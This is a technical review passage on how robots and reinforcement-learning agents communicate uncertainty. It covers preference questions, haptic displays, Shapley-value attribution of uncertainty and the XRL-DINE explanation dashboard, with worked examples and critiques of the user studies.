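Survey participants rated pairs of looping videos. The survey also asked about their expertise, the difficulty of the tasks and whether they expected the method to work, but it did not ask them to interpret a tree or its variances. The author who labelled trips during training also judged looping videos. Bewley and Lecue plot one leaf's mean and standard deviation as labels accumulate, but only in a figure for readers of their paper. Whether people can interpret leaf variances, or would use them to choose better questions, is therefore untested.

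The number of trips and comparisons behind a leaf may be easier to understand. In the chase task, Bewley and colleagues traced one leaf's low reward for flying below a safe altitude to 30 time steps from four flights. In all 49 comparisons between flights that entered this leaf and flights that entered the neighbouring one, the program chose the flight that stayed above the safe altitude. Such counts would also expose the leaf built from a single time step, which would look certain because its variance is zero.

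## Robot questions that show what the robot has not learned

The reward trees used leaf variances to choose questions, but the people who answered never saw those variances. A question can itself show what a robot is unsure about. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) uses this idea to choose questions. In its example, a robot arm putting away dishes has learned from earlier answers to stack them, but not how high above the table to carry them. Suppose it asks whether to carry the dishes low and stack them or carry them high and leave them scattered. The answer would help it learn the height, but a person watching might conclude that it hasn't learned to stack either.

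### Beliefs and informative questions

The robot scores a trajectory ξ by multiplying each of its measured features, such as height, by a weight and adding up the results:

R(ξ) = θ · f(ξ)

It knows the features f but not the weights θ, which stand for the person's preferences. Its belief is a probability distribution over possible weights, and the spread of this belief is epistemic uncertainty about the reward. After answer q to question Q, Bayes' rule gives

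new belief in θ ∝ P(q | Q, θ) × old belief in θ

Suppose the robot believes the person is equally likely to want the dishes carried low or high, and the better of two options is worth 2 points more to the person. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the person chooses the better option 88 per cent of the time. If they choose the low option, the robot's belief in "low" rises from 50 to 88 per cent. The same answer to a second such question raises it to 98 per cent.

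To learn quickly, the robot needs questions with useful answers. One established rule, volume removal, favours questions whose answers should rule out many possible weights. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that a question offering two identical trajectories gets the best possible score under this rule, although its answer is worthless. They used information gain instead:

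information gain = H(q | Q) − E[H(q | θ, Q)]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the average uncertainty of a person who knows their own preferences. In the example, the gain is 1 − 0.53 = 0.47 bits. If the two heights were so similar that their rewards differed by only 0.1, the robot still couldn't predict the answer, but the person would almost be guessing. The gain would be about 0.002 bits, so the rule avoids such questions.

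Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules with 15 people in two simulations and 12 people using a real robot. Participants answered 15 questions from each rule and found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). In the simulations, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from the information-gain questions (p < 0.05). Bıyık and colleagues also showed that the robot should stop when no remaining question is useful enough to justify asking it, but the person cannot check whether the robot has stopped for a good reason. An easy question can also mislead, as in the example of the scattered dishes. Habibian and colleagues used information gain as the baseline to improve on.

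### What a person infers from a question

To describe what the robot has learned, Habibian and colleagues draw many sets of weights from its belief and find the best trajectory for each. They then summarize these trajectories by the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each feature, and call this summary z. For the dishes, z could be a stacking distance with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0, and a height with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3.

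The summary includes only uncertainty that affects the robot's behaviour. If the robot is unsure whether carrying the dishes low is worth 1 point or 2 but would carry them low either way, the standard deviation for height is zero. The summary suits someone deciding whether to deploy the robot, but it leaves out uncertainty about the reasons for the robot's behaviour.

The person can't see z, so the method needs a model of how they infer it. The model assumes that people expect the options in a question to resemble the learned behaviour:

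P(Q | z) ∝ exp(−‖(μ_Q, σ_Q) − z‖²)

Here μ_Q and σ_Q are the means and standard deviations of the features across the options shown. The person starts with a prior P(z) and multiplies it by this likelihood for each of the last k questions they remember.

| | Stacking distances shown | Heights shown |
|---|---|---|
| Question A | 0 and 0 | 0.2 and 0.8 |
| Question B | 0 and 0.8 | 0.2 and 0.8 |

Suppose these are the only two questions, and the person considers it equally likely that the robot is unsure about height alone or about both features. Question A exactly matches the first possibility, and question B a version of the second with a mean and standard deviation of 0.4 for stacking distance. Seeing question A once raises the probability that the robot knows how to stack from 50 to 58 per cent, and seeing it three times raises it to 72 per cent. Seeing question B three times instead lowers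 it to 28 per cent.

The robot then picks the question with the highest

information gain + λ × (probability the person gives to the true z)

If question A yields 0.47 bits of information and question B yields 0.60, a robot with λ = 0 asks B. With λ = 1, A scores 1.05 and B scores 1.02, so the robot asks A, giving up 0.13 bits to avoid misleading the person. Habibian and colleagues proved that the questions become purely revealing over time, because the information gain shrinks to zero as answers accumulate. The proof assumes that the person's preferences stay fixed and that their answers match those preferences.

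One of their illustrations doesn't fit the formula. As an example of a purely revealing question, they compare a trajectory that starts low and ends high with one that does the reverse. Both have the same average height, so the answer carries no information. But if average height is the feature, σ_Q is zero, so the question would signal certainty about height. Under this model, a question can signal doubt about a feature only if its options differ on that feature, and then the answer will usually be at least slightly informative.

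### Simulated people

Habibian and colleagues simulated 100 people with random preferences, each answering 20 questions. After the last question, the results for a robot arm were:

| How the robot chose questions | Error in the person's inference | Regret | "I don't know" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.69 | 0.02 | 9% |
| Informative only | 0.73 | Below 0.01 | 30% |
| Revealing only | 0.37 | 0.02 | 18% |
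| Combined, λ = 1 | 0.39 | Below 0.01 | 33% |

Regret is the reward lost because the robot's learned behaviour differs from what the person wants. The robot learned as well with the combined rule as with the informative one, and the combined rule's questions were nearly as revealing as those from the revealing rule. In these figures, the combined rule's questions were slightly harder than the informative ones, although Habibian and colleagues call them slightly easier. The difference is not significant (p = 0.642).

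Raising λ from 1 to 10 reduced the error in the person's inference from 0.39 to 0.33 but increased regret from 0.001 to 0.008. At λ = 100, regret reached 0.020, about the same as with random questions. Simulated people who remembered only the latest question never improved their picture of the robot, but those who remembered three did. The simulated people drew their inferences using the formula that the robot was optimising, so the simulations can't show whether real people reason this way.

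### Naming what the robot does not know

An online survey of 50 people tested the formula more directly. Participants watched videos of a robot arm's questions, three at a time, and rated from 1 to 5 how well the robot understood three preferences: its height, its distance from a ball and whether to finish above a bowl. Nobody told them what the robot knew. When the robot was unsure only about height, the average ratings were 2.7 for height, 4.7 for the ball and 4.2 for the bowl. When it was unsure about height and the ball, both averaged 2.2 and the bowl averaged 3.6. In both cases, participants gave significantly lower ratings to the preferences the robot was unsure about (p < 0.001).

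People could therefore tell which preferences were less certain, although 2.7 is barely on the unsure side of the midpoint. All the questions came from the revealing rule, so the survey doesn't show how much worse people would have done with informative or random ones. A second survey of 50 people found no significant difference between questions that varied several uncertain features at once and questions that varied one at a time (p = 0.66).

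Ten people then taught a real robot arm to stack dishes, mark a target and sort objects. They did each task once with the informative rule and once with the combined rule, answering eight questions each time.

| Average rating, out of 7 | Informative | Combined | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions were easy | 4.12 | 5.40 | < 0.01 |
| Questions revealed what the robot had learned | 3.12 | 5.22 | < 0.01 |
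| Robot focused on specific parts of the task | 3.72 | 4.97 | < 0.01 |
| Learned behaviour matched preferences | 5.47 | 5.92 | 0.23 |

The tests have 78 degrees of freedom, far more than ten people would allow, so the analysis appears to treat repeated ratings by the same person as independent. That makes the p-values too small, although the two-point gap on the question about revealing is large.

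In another study, with ten new participants, Habibian and colleagues prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up, but it could still learn which shelf to use and how far back to place the cup. After 12 questions, participants rated the robot's knowledge from 1 to 7. With the informative rule, they gave 4.50 for the shelf and 4.15 for the distance, so they were unsure about things the robot had learned. With the combined rule, they gave 6.05 and 6.60.

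Habibian and colleagues report that participants in the combined condition also recognised that the robot hadn't learned the cup. This result matters most for detecting gaps in a robot's knowledge, but the journal article's appendix contradicts it. The cup row repeats the figures from the interpretability row, which looks like a copying error. There is therefore clearer evidence that people recognised what the robot had learned than that they noticed what it hadn't.

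### Deciding when the robot is ready

The same ten people also taught the robot to stack dishes. They answered up to 12 questions and could deploy the robot whenever they thought it was ready. It usually reached acceptable regret after two to four questions. With the combined rule, participants typically deployed it after about six. With the informative rule, they answered all 12 and never chose to deploy it. The revealing questions therefore roughly halved the teaching, although people still answered a few more questions than necessary.

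This result measures behaviour, which makes it more convincing than ratings. But the robot could always learn this task, so anyone who eventually trusted it was right to do so. Appropriate reliance also requires people to hold back a robot that has learned the wrong thing. Participants didn't face that decision, because they weren't asked whether to deploy the robot in the sorting task, where it had a permanent gap.

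### When the questions mislead

What a person infers about the robot's knowledge depends on why they think it chose its questions. If they believed the questions were random, they would learn nothing from them about what the robot knows. A robot that is only gathering information can mislead a person who expects every question to show what it has learned, as happened in the informative condition.

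A feature that stays constant across the robot's questions is especially ambiguous. The robot may have learned it, or the questions available to the robot may not vary it. In the studies with the real arm, the robot chose from a set of 100 to 200 questions, made by adding random noise to an initial trajectory. If none of those trajectories tilted the dishes, every question would keep them level, and a person could conclude that the robot had learned to keep them level even if it had no feature for tilt.

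A robot that is confident but wrong can look like one that has learned the task. After a person gives several mistaken answers, the robot may settle on the wrong weights and ask questions that closely match its wrong behaviour. Habibian and colleagues see this as an advantage because the person can watch that behaviour and object. The person can notice dishes in the wrong place, but would miss a mistake that appears only in situations the questions leave out. A manufacturer that wanted customers to deploy its robot early could also have it show pairs of nearly identical, competent trajectories, whatever it had learned.

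The timing of questions can be ambiguous too. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023), a robot asks only when the expected gain in Q-value from an answer exceeds a threshold. When it stays silent, the person can't tell whether it is certain or has doubts that wouldn't affect its next action enough to justify a question.

### Putting the doubt into words

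A robot can avoid this guesswork by naming the features it is unsure about. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot uses a person's demonstrations to sort features into well taught, poorly taught and irrelevant. It keeps its belief about the well-taught features, discards its belief about the poorly taught ones and sets the irrelevant weights close to zero. It then chooses questions by information gain, which favours questions about the poorly taught features. With each question, the robot tells the person which features it is uncertain about and asks them to focus on those.

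Twelve people tried a simulated coffee-carrying task with and without the corrected belief and the spoken explanation, in all four combinations. Both improved the reward the robot learned after ten questions (F(1, 11) = 126.68 and 71.92, both p < 0.001), and each helped more when combined with the other. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced workload, but participants did not significantly prefer them. Some disliked focusing on one feature without knowing how to balance it against the rest.

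That complaint matches a problem in the simulations. When the robot gives an explanation, it assumes that the person considers only the feature it names, so it learns nothing from the answer about how to weigh that feature against the others. When one feature was poorly taught, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined.

In the user study, the robot always had the correct list of poorly taught features, so no participant heard it express doubt about a well-taught one. In the simulations, listing a well-taught feature as poorly taught set the robot back at first, but further answers made up the loss. Leaving a poorly taught feature off the list could be harder to notice, because the robot would keep a wrong belief and never mention it. Merker and colleagues measured how well the robot learned, but not whether people could tell when it was ready.

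### Signals by touch and light

Other systems show the robot's uncertainty while a person guides it. *Wrapped Haptic Display for Communicating Physical Robot Learning* (2021) and its successor, *Wrapping Haptic Displays Around Robot Arms to Communicate Learning* (2022), describe inflatable bags wrapped around a robot arm. The pressure rises from 1 psi when the robot is certain to 3 psi when it is completely uncertain, so the person can feel where in the movement it needs more teaching. Both papers compare the wrapped display with a percentage on a screen and with a flat inflatable display on a table.

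*Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback* (2021) combines a headset that shows the robot's likely goals with a wristband that prompts the person to guide it. In a user study, using both signals made people less likely than using only one to keep teaching the robot after it had learned what they wanted. A case study in *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) uses a similar headset to mark the points the robot has learned to reach, and a wristband that alerts the person when the robot approaches one it is unsure about.

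Unlike questions, these signals don't require people to work out why the robot chose a comparison. But a change in pressure shows only how uncertain the robot is at a given position. Someone who feels the bags inflate above the table would know the robot needs help there, but not whether it is unsure about the height, the speed or where to put the dishes.

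## Tracing uncertainty to what the agent observes

*EXPOSURE*, a short paper that Farhadyar and colleagues have submitted to a 2027 conference, traces an agent's uncertainty to the features it observes, such as the squares of a game board. For each feature, the method calculates how much seeing it raises or lowers the agent's certainty.

### Shapley values with two features

The calculation uses Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among its contributors. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a parliament where two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties can pass a law together and none can do so alone, so each gets a third of the credit. For an agent, features replace the parties and a prediction the vote.

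To find a feature's share, one reveals the features one at a time, records how much each changes the prediction, and averages over every possible order:

φ_i = average over all orders of [v(C and i) − v(C)]

C is the set of features revealed before feature i, called a coalition, and v(C) is the prediction when only those features are visible.

Suppose the delivery robot can observe whether school is letting out and whether the weather is dry. School is letting out on a quarter of its trips, and the weather is dry on half of them, whether or not school is letting out. Near-collisions in the square happen on 40 per cent of crossings when school lets out in dry weather, 10 per cent when it lets out in the rain and 5 per cent at all other times. The average is still one in ten, so a robot that observed neither feature would expect a return of 5.1 from the square. Today school is letting out and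 the weather is dry. Observing only that school is letting out lowers the expected return to 2.1, observing only that the weather is dry lowers it to 4.35, and observing both lowers it to −0.9.

If the school comes first, it lowers the prediction by 3. If it comes after the weather, it lowers the prediction by 5.25, from 4.35 to −0.9. Its Shapley value is the average of these two changes, −4.125. The weather lowers the prediction by 0.75 if it comes first and by 3 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is −1.875. The two Shapley values add up to the whole 6-point drop from the average trip's prediction to this one's.

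Shapley proved that only this rule meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the total change, features with identical effects must get identical shares, and a feature that never changes anything must get nothing. The rule must also be linear, meaning that if two predictions are added together, a feature's share of the total is the sum of its shares of each.

### Splitting the variance of the return

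*EXPOSURE* replaces the prediction v(C) with a measure of uncertainty. It starts from the variance of the return G after a given action and splits it with the law of total variance:

Var(G | C) = Var(Q | C) + E[Var(G | all features) | C]

Here "| C" means that only the features in C are visible, and Q is the Q-value the agent would predict if it saw every feature. The first term on the right, observational uncertainty, arises because different values of the hidden features would give different Q-values. The second, inherent uncertainty, is the variance that would remain under full observation, averaged over the possible values of the hidden features.

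| Visible to the robot | Observational | Inherent | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 5.25 | 30.75 | 36 |
| School letting out | 9 | 66 | 75 |
| Dry weather | 9.19 | 38.25 | 47.44 |
| Both | 0 | 96 | 96 |

Farhadyar and colleagues attribute the reduction in variance to features, so a positive Shapley value means that a feature makes the agent more certain. For observational uncertainty, the school's value is +2.72 and the weather's is +2.53. For inherent uncertainty, their values are −46.5 and −18.75. Both features are accurate and worth knowing, but overall both make the robot much less certain, because a 40 per cent risk leaves the outcome more open than a 10 per cent one. A negative value is therefore not a sign of a faulty sensor.

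The table also shows why a Shapley value isn't the effect of seeing one feature by itself. Seeing only the school raises observational uncertainty from 5.25 to 9, because the weather matters most when school is letting out. The school's Shapley value is positive only because seeing the school after the weather removes all the remaining uncertainty.

Neither part is epistemic uncertainty. A perfectly trained agent would still have observational uncertainty if a feature were hidden from it, and no agent has any under full observation. The names can be confusing in games with hidden information. In Minesweeper, a player opens squares on a grid while avoiding hidden mines. Most people would call the mines' positions missing information, but they are not among the features the agent observes even under full observation, so uncertainty about them counts as inherent.

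### Uncertainty about the hidden features

The method also explains the entropy of the agent's belief about the hidden features. Hiding the weather from the robot adds 1 bit, because dry and wet are equally likely. Hiding whether school is letting out adds 0.81 bits, because it usually isn't. The weather therefore gets more credit than the school for narrowing the belief, although it gets slightly less for reducing observational uncertainty.

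The two measures differ because entropy includes every possibility, even those that don't affect the return. At other times of day, the risk is 5 per cent in any weather, so a robot that knows school is not letting out but can't see the weather has 1 bit of entropy and zero observational uncertainty. The variance is more useful for deciding whether to cross the square, while the entropy is more useful for checking whether the agent has learned which situations are likely.

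### What Shapley values attribute

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) argued that earlier uses of Shapley values in reinforcement learning were incorrect or incomplete. Their 2025 paper separates three things that features can explain: the action an agent takes, the return it obtains by acting on those features, and an estimate of that return. The last two are easy to confuse. In their tic-tac-toe example, two perfect players always draw, so the expected return is 0 on every board. On a board where the agent must block the opponent's line, the opponent's two marks get the most credit for the return obtained, because an agent that couldn't see them might lose. Every square gets zero credit for the estimated return, because no square changes the estimate.

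The expected-return explanation in *EXPOSURE* is of this last kind, and its explanations of uncertainty have the same form. They show what a feature reveals about the spread of returns, not how much worse the agent would do without it.

A feature can also get credit without affecting the agent's decisions. Beechey and colleagues describe a car that follows the arrows on road signs and ignores the distances. On its route, the sign pointing right always shows 10 miles and the sign pointing left always shows 2. Their method fills in a hidden feature from situations that match the visible ones, so either feature reveals the other and each gets half the credit for the turn. *EXPOSURE* fills in hidden features the same way. Farhadyar and colleagues want users to see whether an agent's certainty rests on plausible features or on a shortcut, but correlated features would share the credit whichever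 one the network used. A method can instead fill in hidden features without regard to the visible ones. An unused feature then gets no credit, but the agent has to make predictions for situations that never occur, such as a sign pointing right with a distance of 2 miles.

### Uncertainty in ordinary predictions

Work on uncertainty attribution began outside reinforcement learning. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) starts with an outcome whose mean depends only on a feature X and whose variance depends only on a feature Z. Standard Shapley values assign all the credit to X, even though Z determines how wide the error bar should be. The paper attributes entropy instead, which gives Z credit too.

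One test used a benchmark where five features determined the mean and another five the variance. The method's attributions for each quantity clustered around zero for the five features that didn't affect it. In another experiment, a little noise was added to one feature in each of four datasets, and the method traced the extra uncertainty to that feature.

In their experiments, Watson and colleagues average the uncertainty that would remain if every feature were visible, which has the same form as inherent uncertainty in *EXPOSURE*. They leave out the further uncertainty from not knowing the hidden features, which corresponds to the observational part. They also cover epistemic uncertainty, using an ensemble of models. They take the entropy of the averaged prediction and subtract the average entropy of the separate predictions. The remainder comes from disagreement between the models, and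 Shapley values can attribute it to features. On images of handwritten digits, for example, the upper loop of a 9 reduced the model's epistemic uncertainty about whether it was a 4. They left reinforcement learning to future work.

### One network for acting and explaining

Computing Shapley values requires a prediction for every coalition, or subset, of features, but an ordinary agent has only learned to act on complete observations. The common solution is to train a surrogate network that imitates the agent's predictions when some features are hidden. The explanation then describes the surrogate, which may handle hidden features differently from the agent.

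Farhadyar and colleagues instead train one network with three parts. An encoder turns an observation, which may have hidden features, into a belief. This belief is a probability distribution over a short list of numbers summarising the situation. A value head turns samples from the belief into a mean and a variance of the return for each action. A decoder fills in the hidden features.

During training, the network sees complete observations and copies with randomly hidden features. One part of the loss pulls the belief from each incomplete copy towards the belief from the full observation and rewards the decoder for filling the gaps correctly. The other trains the value head. Its mean moves towards the usual Q-learning target, and its variance towards

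(newer estimate of the return − old estimate)² + predicted variance from the next state

If the old estimate is 0.5, the newer one is 0.8 and the next state has a predicted variance of 0.16, the target is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25.

To act, the agent encodes the full observation and picks the action with the highest mean. To explain an action, it encodes each coalition, and the value head gives the expected return and the inherent uncertainty. The decoder also generates many possible completions, and the variance of the Q-values across them estimates the observational uncertainty.

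Farhadyar and colleagues say that the explanations come from the agent itself. This is true in that the agent and its explanations share the same weights, but the agent never acts on an incomplete observation, and the value head trains only on beliefs from complete ones. Its predictions for hidden features are reliable only if the encoder has learned to place incomplete observations correctly. They suggest comparing the method with a separately trained network that fills in missing features, to see whether joint training helps.

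### Tests against exact values

Tic-tac-toe's 9 squares give 512 coalitions and 4 × 4 Minesweeper's 16 squares give 65,536, few enough to calculate exact Shapley values. Farhadyar and colleagues searched each game completely to find the best policy and how often each board occurs under it. They then calculated reference values by averaging each agent's own full-board predictions over the boards that matched the visible squares. Comparing an agent with these values tests whether it handles hidden squares correctly, but not whether its Q-values and variances for complete boards are correct.

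The tic-tac-toe opponent either moved at random or played perfectly except for a share of random moves, which fell from 100 to 5 per cent during training. Minesweeper had three mines. One baseline was a DQN with a surrogate, and the other was a DQN trained directly on incomplete boards, without a belief. Both also had extra outputs for estimating variance. The scores are Spearman correlations averaged over three training runs. A Spearman correlation compares the order of two lists and equals 1 when the orders are identical.

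| Game | Quantity explained | EXPOSURE | DQN trained on incomplete boards | DQN with surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe, random opponent | Expected return | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| | Observational uncertainty | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| | Inherent uncertainty | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Tic-tac-toe, strong opponent | Expected return | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| | Observational uncertainty | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
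| | Inherent uncertainty | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Minesweeper | Expected return | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| | Inherent uncertainty | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

The new method also scored highest on observational uncertainty in Minesweeper. Only this method explains belief entropy, with correlations of 0.76 against the random tic-tac-toe opponent, 0.56 against the strong one, and 0.59 in Minesweeper.

The advantage is clear for uncertainty, but the explanations are still rough. With five features, the correlation is 0.4 when the most important one drops to fourth place and the next three each move up one. Explanations of observational uncertainty against the strong opponent have a correlation of 0.42, so they could easily highlight the wrong square.

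Network size doesn't seem to explain the advantage. The new network has about four times as many parameters as the DQN trained on incomplete boards, but enlarging that DQN to a similar size did not eliminate the advantage. Farhadyar and colleagues also estimated the effect of hidden squares in the same way for every agent, using 10,000 sampled boards, and the correlations then differed by at most 0.06. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from how the method handles hidden squares, not from better Q-values.

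The agent could be explainable without playing worse. Against the strong tic-tac-toe opponent, it won 8.8 per cent of games, compared with 9.5 per cent for the DQN trained on incomplete boards, 8.4 per cent for the DQN with a surrogate and 9.8 per cent for optimal play. In Minesweeper it won 75.5 per cent, compared with 49.5 per cent for a baseline and 87.9 per cent for optimal play. The size of the agent's lead over the baseline is uncertain because the baseline's win rate had a standard deviation of 11.9 points over only three runs.

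### Where the method stops

Farhadyar and colleagues acknowledge that their split leaves out epistemic uncertainty. If the robot's 40 per cent risk had been estimated from only five crossings, the explanation would still show an inherent variance of 96. If the true risk were 20 per cent, the correct figure would be 64.

An agent's missing knowledge can look like randomness in its environment. In the training example, the squared difference of 0.09 may come from a random outcome or from an old estimate that was too low. The formula adds it to the variance in both cases, so a poorly trained agent can overstate how random its environment is. Retraining would help reveal this. Farhadyar and colleagues trained each agent three times and report how much the correlations varied between runs, but not whether individual explanations changed.

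Agreement in rank does not establish calibration. Doubling every predicted variance would leave all the correlations for inherent uncertainty unchanged, because the order of the squares would stay the same. A user could learn which square affects the risk most and still badly misjudge how large the risk is.

The remaining limit they name is scaling. Each extra feature doubles the number of coalitions, so 40 features have more than a trillion. Watson and colleagues calculate that at this size, sampling just over 0.1 per cent of coalitions covers half of the weight in the Shapley average, but covering 90 per cent of the weight takes more than half of the coalitions. Farhadyar and colleagues point to FastSVERL, the method in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), as a way to avoid calculating every explanation from scratch. Larger problems would also need a new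 kind of test, because there would be no exact values to compare with.

They report no user study. A full explanation of one tic-tac-toe move has four maps of nine squares, or 36 squares in total, more than the 24 reward bars that people struggled with in the strategy game. Experts can misread Shapley values too. In their 2023 paper, Beechey and colleagues accidentally swapped the values for a taxi's horizontal and vertical position, then explained the swapped values by considering only some of the possible coalitions. They corrected the mistake in 2025 and called for user studies based on real uses.

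### Combining features with reward components

Reward components show what makes up an action's expected return, and features show which observations changed the prediction. In the robot's case, the RDX shows that the side street is 8 points better on safety today, but it doesn't include the school or the weather. Both appear in the Shapley values, which don't show that the whole 6-point drop in the square's return comes from safety.

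For expected returns, Shapley values are easy to combine with reward decomposition because they are linear. A feature's Shapley value for the total Q-value is the sum of its Shapley values for each component's Q-value, calculated separately. Of the side street's 8-point safety advantage, 2 points are the average over all trips, 4.125 come from the school and 1.875 from the weather. All the components must describe the same policy, as they do under drQ, and the same rule must fill in hidden features for every component.

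Attributing variances requires more information, because they also depend on the covariances between components. The robot's four components have four variances and six covariances, each with an observational and an inherent part. That makes 20 quantities to attribute to every feature. The value head in *EXPOSURE* predicts only one variance per action, so it would need new outputs for the rest.

Comparing two actions is harder still. The observational part of the difference is straightforward because the agent can predict both Q-values for the same completed observation. The inherent part depends on the covariance between the two actions' outcomes, or whether they would turn out well or badly together. The robot can take only one route on each trip, so it cannot estimate this covariance from experience unless a simulator can replay the same pedestrians for both routes. Estimating epistemic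 uncertainty would require repeating the whole calculation for every member of an ensemble and reporting how much each attribution varies.

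## Dashboards that mark important or unfamiliar decisions

An agent that runs for weeks makes thousands of decisions, too many for anyone to read a bar chart or a set of Shapley values for each one. In *Explaining Online Reinforcement Learning Decisions of Self-Adaptive Systems*, Feit, Metzger and Pohl (2022) combined reward decomposition with a filter that picks out decisions worth explaining. Their dashboard, XRL-DINE, is for software engineers who need to check whether an agent behaves sensibly and whether they gave it the right reward function.

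### A web application with three goals

Feit and colleagues tried the dashboard on SWIM, a simulated web application whose agent adapts to changing traffic. The agent can add or remove a server, raise or lower a "dimmer" that sets how many requests get optional content such as recommendations, or do nothing. The reward's three components are user satisfaction, revenue and running costs, with weights of 4, 2 and 1. User satisfaction falls as pages get slower. The agent learns separate Q-values for each component with the drQ update.

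The dashboard's first element, Important Interaction, marks a decision if the agent didn't choose the best action for some component and that component's Q-values differ enough between actions. A sentence next to the mark names the action that would have served that component's goal best and the goal that outweighed it. Engineers can set how large the difference must be. Across 62,000 time steps, changing this threshold varied the share of marked decisions from almost none to all.

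The second element, Reward Channel Extremum, marks peaks and troughs in the expected return. A state is a peak if every action leads to a state worth less, and a trough if every action leads to one worth more. The agent doesn't predict which state comes next, so XRL-DINE trains another network to do so from past experience. A mark therefore depends on learned predictions of both the expected return and the next state, and an error in either can create a false peak or hide a real one.

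The third element, Reward Channel Dominance, is a stacked column for each action. One version stacks the component Q-values themselves. The other first subtracts the value of each component's worst action, so that nothing is negative. For the delivery robot's original junction, this gives:

| | Time | Battery | Delivery | Safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side street | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
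| Square | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.71 |

The side street is still ahead by 0.29, because the subtraction changes both routes' values by the same amount. However, the subtraction can make estimation errors look like influence. Suppose one of SWIM's components is equally good under all five actions, and its Q-value estimates have independent errors, each with a standard error of 1. The lowest of the five estimates will be 1.16 below the true value on average, so the component will add an average of 1.16 to each column, even though it gives no reason to prefer any action.

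The dashboard shows these elements along a timeline with the system's measurements, the rewards it received and the actions it took. In one example, the agent responded to rising traffic by lowering the dimmer from 0.1 to 0 and cutting servers from ten to eight, which sacrificed revenue. Adding a server would have been better for revenue throughout. Just before the agent added one, leaving the system alone scored only slightly higher than adding a server. User satisfaction wasn't enough to decide between the two options, so the small contribution from running costs decided it.

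Feit and colleagues suggest that engineers could use this insight to adjust the reward function. But when a small component decides a close comparison, a small error in that component can reverse the result. Engineers might then change the reward weights in response to an error that arose by chance in training.

### Importance and certainty

XRL-DINE adapts an earlier measure that classified an agent as certain in a given state if it almost always took the same action there, and uncertain if it took many different ones. The original measure doesn't work for a trained agent that always picks the action with the highest Q-value. Such an agent would count as certain whether its two options were worth 5.39 and 5.38 or 5.39 and −50, because it would make the same choice every time.

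Feit and colleagues instead measure how unequal the Q-values are, and they changed the name from "certain" to "important" because the meaning had changed. One way to measure inequality is Pielou's evenness index:

J = −Σ p log p / log n

Here n is the number of actions and p is each action's share. J is 1 when the shares are equal and 0 when one action has the entire share, so 1 − J measures inequality. Q-values can be negative and don't add up to 1, so they have to be turned into shares first. A simple way is to subtract the lowest value from each Q-value, then divide each result by the sum of the results.

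Suppose the robot can also take a canal path but crosses the square because that is fastest. It has had no near-collisions in four trips along the side street, one in ten trips along the canal and one in four trips across the square. At 20 points per near-collision, these rates give the safety values in the first row. The second row gives the correct values if the true risks are 15, 10 and 5 per cent respectively.

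| Safety Q-value | Side street | Canal path | Square | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from few trips | 0 | −2 | −5 | 0.40 |
| Correct | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0.42 |

The learned values are widely spaced, but their order is completely wrong. With a threshold of 0.3, the dashboard would mark the robot's choice as a sacrifice of safety for speed. It would not mark the choice if the values were correct, because the square is also the safest route. The inequality score is almost the same in both cases, since it depends only on how the values are spaced.

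The filter can also miss decisions that deserve attention. In a situation the agent has never encountered, its network might give every action a similar Q-value, so no component would reach the threshold and the dashboard would skip the decision.

*A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems* (Metzger, Laufer and colleagues, 2023), a preprint from the same group, renamed these marks "Uncertain Action" but kept nearly the same rule. An action now counted as uncertain if its Q-value was very different from the others. The name is confusing here because a large gap normally makes a choice easier. It fits the rule's other condition better, which marks where one goal would call for a different action, though even an agent with perfectly accurate Q-values would face such conflicts.

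### What engineers could read from the dashboard

The preprint reports an online study with 54 people. They were knowledgeable about software engineering, but 82 per cent were students or researchers and only 11 per cent worked in industry. They used the dashboard for 21 time steps of SWIM to answer eight multiple-choice questions. These covered how the system had reached its current state, why the agent had chosen an action and how certain it was, and which goals it was pursuing. Participants did not see the reward function.

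On average, participants answered 76 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 21 per cent for guessing (p < 0.001). A third got all eight right. The two questions with the fewest correct answers (61 and 63 per cent) were both in the group about the agent's choices and certainty. Participants gave 0.67 correct answers per minute, or one every minute and a half. The preprint mistakenly reports this as two-thirds of a minute per correct answer.

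Participants gave positive answers to 64 per cent of the questions about the dashboard's usefulness and negative answers to 15 per cent. For ease of use, the figures were 53 and 28 per cent. But only 22 participants correctly answered all the control questions about the introductory material, and they got 82 per cent of the tasks right.

Metzger and colleagues left out a control group, arguing that people without the dashboard could only guess. That seems too pessimistic, since a plain timeline of traffic, servers and actions might answer some of the questions, and engineers know that extra servers cost money. The gain over guessing is therefore weak evidence of how much the explanations contributed.

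The journal version, which has the same title (Metzger, Laufer and colleagues, 2024), describes a larger study that divided 73 software engineers into a group with XRL-DINE and a control group without it. The study also measured their confidence in their answers, how useful and easy to use they found the dashboard, and which parts they used. The preprint's 76 per cent comes from the uncontrolled study and does not measure the difference between these two groups.

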